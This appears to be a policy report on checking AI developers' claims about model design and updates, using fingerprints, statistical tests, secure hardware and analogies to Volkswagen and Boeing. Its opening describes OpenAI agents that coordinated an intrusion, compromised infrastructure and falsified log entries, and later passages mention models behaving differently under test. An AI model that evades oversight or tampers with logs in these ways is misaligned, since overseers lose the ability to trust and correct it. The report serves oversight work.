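OpenAI first invited the outside investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten at night, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Cotra said they did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public account would have been seriously incomplete.

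On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This let Wijk and colleagues test whether anything important was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their dataset covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any evaluator who depends on a company for data could use this method if the company keeps two records of the same events.

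In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries as small experiments, although the investigators found the false entries easy to spot. METR therefore now argues that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure. A disclosure rule should require the same protection, because an inspector learns little from logs that the system under inspection can edit.

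OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a high-level account of the terms. It limited raw quotations from the chains of thought to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they wrote that it had not, apart from redactions noted in the text. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced their editorial judgement, though they stood by their conclusions.

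Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He would have prioritized the later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. His criticism is fair, but voluntary access still produced the fullest public account of the attack. OpenAI alone decided what the investigation would cover, though it shared data generously within that scope.

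### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more permanent outside checks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Reuters then reported that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

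CNA reported on 15 October that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start on a lower tier, where they do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

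Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR's access. METR can therefore examine most of how Anthropic judges risk but may be unable to confirm whether any layer of Claude runs twice. Redwood designed its interview method for this situation, but it would work only if Anthropic let its staff answer questions about depth.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, all limited to particular projects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review tests of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), and Goodfire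 will study the models' internals.

The fourth evaluator, Apollo Research, has the assignment closest to disclosure. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. It may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This arrangement is clever because OpenAI must either stand behind what its employees said or risk having its refusal made public.

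| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Six people | Six people |
| Time | Six days | Not reported | Four months |
| Access to staff | Nine researchers, in some depth | Not reported in detail | People selected by OpenAI |
| Architecture | Outside the agreed questions | Off limits | Not among the questions |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential material, but not of a finding because it is unfavourable |

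Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of each team and can choose which staff they speak to. thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the access is far less than Altman promised. That criticism is hard to answer, but four months of work with source code could still reveal far more than any system card, if the code includes the parts that matter.

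An evaluator that depends on a developer for other income has a reason to be lenient, even when its contract allows it to publish anything. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

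### Fingerprints of the weights

Technical methods can reduce how much outsiders have to trust people. The simplest is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits for a file of any size. If a single weight changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, so a developer can publish it without revealing the design.

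A developer would record a new fingerprint at every update, in a log held by a regulator or another outside body. Each entry would include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later change to an old entry would be obvious. This would take little time or storage. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, and a computer that processes one gigabyte a second can fingerprint it in 17 minutes. Even for a model updated as often as Cursor's Composer, a year of fingerprints would take up about 56 kilobytes.

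Signing model files in this way is a mature technique. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for it. The EU's documentation form already asks for evidence that a model is authentic. A fingerprint can serve as this evidence for files that the developer distributes, but a web address is enough for a model offered online, which is how customers use most frontier models.

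Suppose a developer states that its model's weights did not change between 1 March and 1 June. An evaluator watches the company calculate a fingerprint on the first date and again on the second, and the two match. This proves that the two files are identical, down to the last weight. It leaves several things open:

- The file may not be the one that answered users. The company could have fingerprinted a stored copy while its servers ran another version.
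- The weights may have changed on 2 March and changed back on 31 May.
- The company may have added an adapter, a small extra set of weights that alters a model's behaviour while the main file stays the same. Separate versions for particular customers often work like this.
- The system prompt, the stored memories or the number of passes through looped layers may have changed. The developer's statement would still be true, although the model might behave very differently.

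A mismatch can also occur when the weights are unchanged, because saving them in a different format changes the fingerprint. The evaluator would have to ask what happened before drawing any conclusion.

The evaluator can close most of these gaps with little effort. The fingerprint should cover every file that influences an answer, including adapters, and the evaluator should take it from a working server chosen at random. Unannounced visits help detect temporary changes. If the company ran different weights on nine of the 92 days, one visit on a random day would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching the change, and visits on ten different random days would have a 66 per cent chance. A fingerprint log would have recorded the GPT-4o update of April 2025 on the day it went live, but it would not have shown that the new model flattered people.

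### Statistical tests from outside

Users without access to the servers can still look for changes in what a model writes. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers, collected by sending the same prompts many times to a reference model and to the online service. Individual answers will differ because language models choose words partly at random, so the test measures how similar answers are within each sample and between the two. If answers from different samples are less alike than chance would explain, the service isn't producing the same distribution of text as the reference.

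The test detected a typical alteration 77.5 per cent of the time with only about ten answers per prompt. In 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave measurably different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions.

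For a closed model, the tester has to collect the reference answers before the period being checked, because the old version may not be available later. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a daily test of a model that never changed would raise about 18 in a year. Developers could make the test far more sensitive by giving evaluators the probability of each token as well as the text, but that information also makes a model easier to copy.

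A positive result shows that something changed, which might be the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. A negative result is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. A company that recognised the tester's account could also send it the old version, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Still, anyone can run this check without permission, so it would suit journalists and researchers who want to know whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce changes to ChatGPT.

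### Replaying part of the training

A developer can also report how it trained a model, which fingerprints of the finished weights can't verify. In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the results closely match the weights saved at the end. They won't match exactly, because large computers add numbers in slightly different orders.

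Replaying 1 per cent of a run costs about 1 per cent of the original computing bill, or $1 million for a $100 million run. The chance of detecting a false record depends on how much of the record is false. If a developer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and misreported 100 of them, replaying ten at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one misreported interval. If it misreported only one interval, the chance would be 1 per cent.

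Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described in 2023, adds checks on the data. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so one check tests whether a saved copy of the model does this for the data that the developer claims it had just used. Researchers have shown that some training records of these kinds can be forged. The published experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and frontier developers don't routinely use either method.

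A replay could confirm which data and rewards went into a particular update, or whether a grader received the chain of thought during the selected intervals. It requires access to the training data and code, so it is at least as intrusive as an inspection. A regulator would probably want it only for a serious dispute. Developers would still have to keep the records a replay needs from the start, because nobody can create them honestly afterwards.

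### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware, producing a message called an attestation. If the fingerprint also covers the weights, an outsider can confirm which model produced an answer, which closes the first gap in the March-to-June example.

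MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises an enclave's guarantees as privacy, because the computer's owner cannot read the data in use, and veracity, because the owner cannot secretly run different code. These guarantees normally protect one user against a cloud provider, but in an evaluation both sides have secrets. The developer wants to hide its weights, and the evaluator wants to hide its questions so that nobody can train a model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both. One solution is for the two sides to agree in advance on open-source code that runs in the enclave and releases only the final score. The report that MINT Research summarises describes an evaluation with Singapore's AI Safety Institute that used a private set of prompts about harmful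 content.

Nvidia has sold AI processors with this kind of protection since its H100 generation, so the method no longer depends on special equipment. But in October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract its attestation keys. This attack matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer being checked often controls the building that houses the servers. A regulator could require seals, cameras or a data centre run by someone else. An attestation also covers only the machine that signed it, so an evaluator would need attestations from all the servers, or from a random selection of live traffic.

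### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, much like a fingerprint. With each answer, it can supply a mathematical proof that the answer came from running those weights on the given input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Creating the proof is the slow part. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes about a second. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a model with 500 billion weights would need more than nine hours. A 2025 system called zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, in under 25 seconds. At those speeds, an evaluator could demand proofs for a few disputed answers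 but not for ordinary traffic.

Zero-knowledge proof systems usually hide a model's weights but assume that its architecture is public, because the verifier has to know which calculation the developer is proving. This doesn't help a company that wants to keep looped layers secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to showing which version of a model answered than to confirming the model's depth.

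### Choosing a check

Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build the means of verification before adopting any policy on chains of thought. Much of this would be ordinary administration, such as keeping a log for fingerprints and legally protecting staff who talk to evaluators. The easiest adequate check depends on the fact being checked, and for the architecture it mostly means asking the right people.

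| Design fact | Cheapest adequate check | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, looped layers and number of passes | Signed figure, separate staff interviews and a protected whistleblowing channel | Inspect the model's settings if the answers conflict |
| Whether the number of passes can increase | Evaluator runs the model at several settings | Inspect the range used in training |
| Internal prototypes with new designs | Interviews and whistleblowing | Inspect records of large training runs |
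| Whether a grader read the chain of thought | Inspect random grader inputs and rerun the grader with altered reasoning | Replay selected parts of training |
| Memory or messages kept as internal numbers | Inspect stored records and the software that writes them | Compare two independent records of the same events |
| Frequency of weight updates | Fingerprint log covering every live version | Unannounced checks on randomly chosen servers |
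| No change in weights between two dates | Logged fingerprints, including adapters, with unannounced checks | Attestation from secure hardware |
| Data and rewards used in an update | Signed description and inspection of training settings | Replay selected parts of training |
| Which version gave a particular answer | Version number attached to the answer and matched to the log | Attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof for a few disputed answers |

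## What happened when car and aircraft makers had to disclose control software?

US law required Volkswagen to list every piece of software that changed how its cars' emission controls worked. The company left out the most important piece and sold almost 600,000 diesel vehicles before regulators caught it. Boeing had no equally specific duty when it developed MCAS, a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. Congress created such a duty in 2020. Both companies kept a design feature from officials who would have treated the product differently if they had understood that feature.

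### The rule on emission control devices

A car's engine computer may sometimes turn down the emission controls, for example to prevent damage when the engine overheats. US law calls any design element that does this an auxiliary emission control device (AECD), even if it is only a few lines of software. An AECD senses temperature, speed, gear "or any other parameter" and uses the reading to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls.

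Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) lists what an application had to include while Volkswagen was selling these cars. The manufacturer had to list every auxiliary emission control device (AECD), state what each one sensed and controlled, and justify it, in detail if it made the emission controls less effective. The manufacturer also had to explain why none of these devices was a defeat device.

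A defeat device is an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, unless one of three exceptions applies: the official test already covers the conditions in which it operates, it protects the vehicle from damage or accident, or the engine needs it to start. The manufacturer's authorised representative signs the application for a certificate and states that the vehicles comply. The EPA can reject the justification for an AECD and then the whole application (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It can also demand schematics, calibration settings and anything else it needs to rule out a defeat device.

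The rule covers design facts as well as test results, so a manufacturer has to report an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) even if the car passes every test. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required makers of heavy vehicles to describe all their AECDs.

### What Volkswagen left out

The fullest official account is the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true in January 2017. Around 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were about to become much stricter. Their supervisors realised they couldn't build one that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers.

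Regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and ran the emission controls properly during the test. On the road, it reduced them so much that the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of NOx.

Several engineers objected. One warned colleagues in May 2006 that the function, which came from Audi, was purely a way to beat the test and absolutely could not be used in the American project. That November, staff explained the software to the supervisor of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

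The software later became harder to detect. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it recognized a test. To help it recognize tests more reliably, they had it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen put the new version in new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance. In 2014, employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

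Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a different defeat device for larger 3-litre engines. These engines inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove NOx, and the software made them inject less of it on the road than in emissions tests. Using less AdBlue let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage, and let drivers go further between services.

In meetings with the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), Volkswagen employees described the emission controls in detail but omitted the software that turned them down. The supervisors knew that Volkswagen would not get the certificates if it applied honestly. The duty to disclose couldn't prevent the fraud because Volkswagen had already decided to break the emission limit, and lying on the application was part of that plan.

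### How road tests exposed the gap

The EPA's laboratory tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither these tests nor the manufacturers' own checks on cars in use had revealed a problem. More tests of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the software was designed to pass them.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, made the discovery by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the NOx allowed in the official test. The researchers had not seen the software and did not know why the emissions were so high.

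Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer regulators' questions while hiding the cause. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The deception began to fail when regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device two weeks later, about 18 months after it learned of the study.

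EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. The cars with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the NOx standard, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. The standard for most of these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, so a car driven 12,000 miles a year could legally emit about 0.84 kilograms of NOx, but would emit about 34 kilograms at 40 times the limit. In 2015, Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated the total excess NOx from the 2-litre cars at nearly 37,000 tonnes, enough to cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

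### How far the omission helped prosecutors

The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly leave material information out of a document the law requires, so prosecutors could base part of their case on what was missing from the applications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's civil complaint also alleged that Volkswagen had sold cars designed differently from those it described to regulators.

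On 19 November 2015, Audi admitted that the larger engines contained at least three undisclosed AECDs, but conceded only that one of them was a defeat device. In July 2016, it acknowledged that elements of two met the definition of a defeat device. The list made the omission clear as soon as regulators could compare it with the software, but the argument over which features were illegal took another eight months.

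The disclosure duty made the case simpler, but prosecutors could probably have won without it. They had much other evidence, including internal emails and hundreds of interviews. About 40 employees had deleted thousands of files, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. The conspiracy charge covered fraud against customers and violations of the Clean Air Act, and two further charges concerned the destruction of evidence and false labels on imported cars. Volkswagen pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the omission alone was enough to convict.

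Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It also had to compensate owners and pay to reduce pollution. *The Volkswagen 'Dieselgate' Clean Air Act Settlement* (2020) values the three civil settlements at more than $20 billion, or about $34,000 per vehicle.

Volkswagen also tried to hide evidence. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, this obstruction of justice raised its culpability score from 8 to 11, which increased the lowest recommended fine from $13.7 billion to $17.1 billion. Prosecutors then deducted about 20 per cent for cooperation and $11 billion for what the company was already paying, leaving a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

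### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some manoeuvres, the engines generate extra lift that pushes the nose up. The pilot's control column then becomes too light to meet the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification rules. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down without a command from the pilot by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

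In the original design, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test flights in early 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where g-forces are normal. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser almost as far as it would go.

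### What the FAA and pilots were not told

Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS look minor. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (September 2020) describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could require more certification work and pilot training. They discussed describing it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

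In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals. The officials who agreed believed MCAS had only its original, limited function. That November, Forkner learned that it also worked at low speed and wrote to a colleague, a fellow pilot, that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that the two pilots had then deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. That group removed MCAS from its July 2017 report on the aircraft, and most pilots flew the MAX without knowing MCAS existed.

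The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in October 2019 that Boeing gave separate groups fragments of information about MCAS. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have examined MCAS much more closely if they had fully known how it worked.

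The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. According to the House committee, one of these employees asked colleagues in 2015 whether a single failed angle sensor could cause problems for MCAS, but the FAA never heard about the question.

On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was dangerously high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in a few minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name about two weeks later, and the FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, a similar false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised, but could not move the stabiliser back by hand.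 They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

### The 2020 disclosure duty

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 requires manufacturers of large airliners to send the FAA safety-critical information, even where the FAA has delegated approval of the design to the manufacturer's own staff. Most of the categories of information it requires correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS.

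| What the manufacturer must disclose | How it would have applied to MCAS |
|---|---|
| Design, purpose and failure modes of any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew | Covers MCAS, whatever Boeing called it |
| The same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle | Not relevant; MCAS worked only with the autopilot off |
| Any failure that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results | Uncertain; Boeing had put an unwanted activation in normal flight in a less serious class |
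| Handling that meets the rules only with the help of software | Covers the reason Boeing built MCAS |
| Safety assessments of these systems | Would include the assessment for MCAS |
| New information or design changes that materially alter an earlier submission | Covers the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |

The FAA must set several points during certification to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Flight manuals must describe any system that acts without a command and what the crew should do if it fails.

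A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must consider how long the manufacturer knowingly withheld the information. An individual who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf can also be fined, and loses any airline transport pilot's licence.

The maximum penalty for a violation is no more than the discount Boeing had promised Southwest on one aircraft. The FAA's power to refuse certification gives Boeing a much stronger incentive to comply, because Boeing can't deliver an airliner without certification.

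Under the 2020 act, companies give information mainly to the regulator, and airlines and pilots receive the part they need through the manuals. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* bars the FAA from publishing some safety information, including companies' voluntary reports and some of the material they submit under the act.

### Defining the feature and catching late changes

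Both laws define what a manufacturer must report by what the feature does, so they apply broadly. The definition of an AECD doesn't mention steering wheels, but it covered Volkswagen's steering-wheel check because that check helped control the emission system. Under the 2020 act, Boeing's reporting duty would be the same whether it called MCAS a new function or an extension of speed trim.

A disclosure rule for AI could use the same approach and define features by what they do. If it required developers to report "recurrent depth", a company might argue that its design was something else. A rule that covered any feature allowing more computation between one readable token and the next would include looped layers, Coconut's feedback of internal numbers, and designs that nobody has named yet. But a broad definition can also cover trivial features. The emissions rule deals with this by requiring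 more detail when a device weakens the emissions controls. An AI rule could likewise require one line about most features and a full explanation of those that reduce what a monitor can read.

Late changes caused trouble in both cases, but for different reasons. The EPA already required manufacturers to report changes made during production, including their purpose and their effect on emissions. Volkswagen told regulators about its 2014 update but lied about its purpose, so a log of updates alone would not have revealed the problem. Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate when Forkner first gave it to the training officials, but nobody corrected it after the design changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting its model's depth before training and then increasing the number of passes before release. The duty to correct an earlier submission may therefore be as important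 as the first report, and the correction has to reach every official who relied on the original.

### Independent tests and personal liability

Finding and explaining the problem took both the test and the disclosure duty. The West Virginia researchers could show that something was wrong because they measured cars in conditions that the manufacturer did not control, but they couldn't identify the cause. CARB eventually got the explanation through its questions and its power to withhold approval.

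Nobody did the equivalent for MCAS before the first crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator without reproducing the faulty sensor reading that could cause one. The pilots in the simulator therefore didn't face the extra warnings that such a reading sets off and that confused the crews in both accidents. An outside tester who knew that MCAS depended on one sensor would have had good reason to test that fault. Design facts can improve independent tests by helping testers choose which faults to try.

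Prosecutors had mixed success against individuals. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, but most were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. American courts imprisoned two people, sentencing Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years and James Liang, an engineer charged earlier, to 40 months. A German court convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025.

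Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed about MCAS. Boeing itself agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A judge dismissed the criminal charge against the company in November 2025, at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to a further settlement.

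At Volkswagen, the people who approved the software also knew what the applications left out. At Boeing, different people designed MCAS, assessed its safety and described it to the FAA, which made it much harder to prove that any one person had lied. Large AI developers divide their work in a similar way to Boeing. A law that requires one named executive to sign a disclosure would have more effect if that executive also had to obtain written confirmation of each fact from the engineers responsible for it.

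### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Any competent laboratory can measure the NOx in a car's exhaust in grams per mile and compare it with a legal limit. That made the West Virginia results persuasive even before anyone could explain them. Monitorability has no agreed unit or legal limit, so a developer could easily dispute an outside evaluator's low score.

The idea of a defeat device also depends on that limit, since the law prohibits features that undermine a required level of emission control. No law requires an AI model to write out a given share of its reasoning, so a feature that shortens the chain of thought doesn't undermine any legal requirement. Officials could require a developer to disclose such a feature but would have no equivalent standard for judging whether it was acceptable.

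Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detection software deliberately and could have described it in a sentence. During training, a language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending or noticing it. A developer can list looped layers, shared caches and weight updates because its engineers built them, but it can't list a tendency it hasn't found. A penalty for knowing omissions would not apply to leaving out such a tendency.

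The West Virginia researchers could drive Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, but OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers and hides the model's raw chain of thought. Volkswagen finally gave in when it risked losing a certificate for its next models. California, New York and Illinois require a report before an AI model is released, but no official approval.

These differences affect what a prosecutor could prove. The government can show that a carmaker's exhaust exceeded the limit and that its application was false. If an AI developer were accused of hiding a design change, the government could show only that its disclosure was false. The disclosure rule would therefore have to define the reportable feature precisely enough for a court to tell whether the developer had left it out.

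## How do other industries report changes to an approved product?

Boeing's description of MCAS became inaccurate when the design changed. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and nuclear plants have rules for such changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get approval for future changes along with the device. Carmakers in Europe and many other countries must show that they manage software updates properly, and then check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. The operator of an American nuclear plant answers a set of written questions before each change and needs permission only if any answer is yes. All three systems let a company make most changes without waiting for an official, which matters to an AI developer that updates its model's weights every week.

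### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. If a manufacturer later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again before selling the new version. This works well enough for a hip implant, but software that uses AI may improve every time the manufacturer retrains it.

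In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), last updated in August 2025, explains how to write a plan for a device that uses AI. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can still apply separately for each change.

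A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will receive it or only some, such as those at one hospital.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

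FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an agency webinar, gives a hypothetical example. A device highlights possible cancers in medical images, and its plan allows the manufacturer to make it faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes the software 20 per cent faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer can release the new version and record the change. The manufacturer then wants to use the device with a different dose of the imaging drug, which needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention doses. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the latest edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions.

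A plan can also cover continuous learning, in which software updates the model automatically. FDA officials said in the webinar that clear limits on what the software may change would help them review such a plan. They also advised manufacturers to include only a few specific, testable changes.

Manufacturers must keep the test data out of training, and FDA recommends collecting it at different sites from the training data. But a manufacturer that retrains often has many chances to pass the test by luck. Suppose a version that has become less accurate still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains and tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. A plan for weekly updates should limit the number of attempts, or at least require a record of the failures.

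Caption Guidance is a real device with a PCCP. FDA authorised it in February 2020, before section 515C existed, and FDA's 2021 action plan for AI devices highlighted the manufacturer's use of the PCCP for later changes. The software uses AI to show a nurse with no ultrasound experience how to move the probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the studies behind the application, eight nurses scanned patients with the software's help, and cardiologists judged whether the pictures were good enough. The manufacturer could test a later version in the same way.

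There is little public evidence about how devices perform after planned changes. FDA reports that manufacturers are strongly interested in the plans, which shows that the plans are convenient but doesn't show that they keep devices safe. In 2020, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system in which medical AI operates, including the people who use it. If a faster device led doctors to check its results less carefully, a test of the software alone would miss the problem.

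### Vehicles: certifying the update process

In countries that use UN vehicle regulations, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system to software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose approved features the manufacturer changes after registration, and since July 2024 to new types in general.

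The manufacturer first sets up a software update management system, the procedures and records it will use for every update. The approval authority checks this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. RDW's *Software updates* explains that the Dutch authority keeps checking compliance during that time and can change or withdraw the certificate early.

The manufacturer then gives the approved software an identification number called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the UN regulation that the software helps the vehicle meet. UL Solutions gives the example of steering software, whose number starts with "RX79" because steering falls under Regulation 79. According to itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the number covers. The number must change when a software change leads to a new or extended approval, but it can stay the same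 after other updates.

Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether:

- it would have to change any entry in the approval documents;
- any test result would no longer cover the updated vehicle;
- a change to the vehicle's functions would affect its approval.

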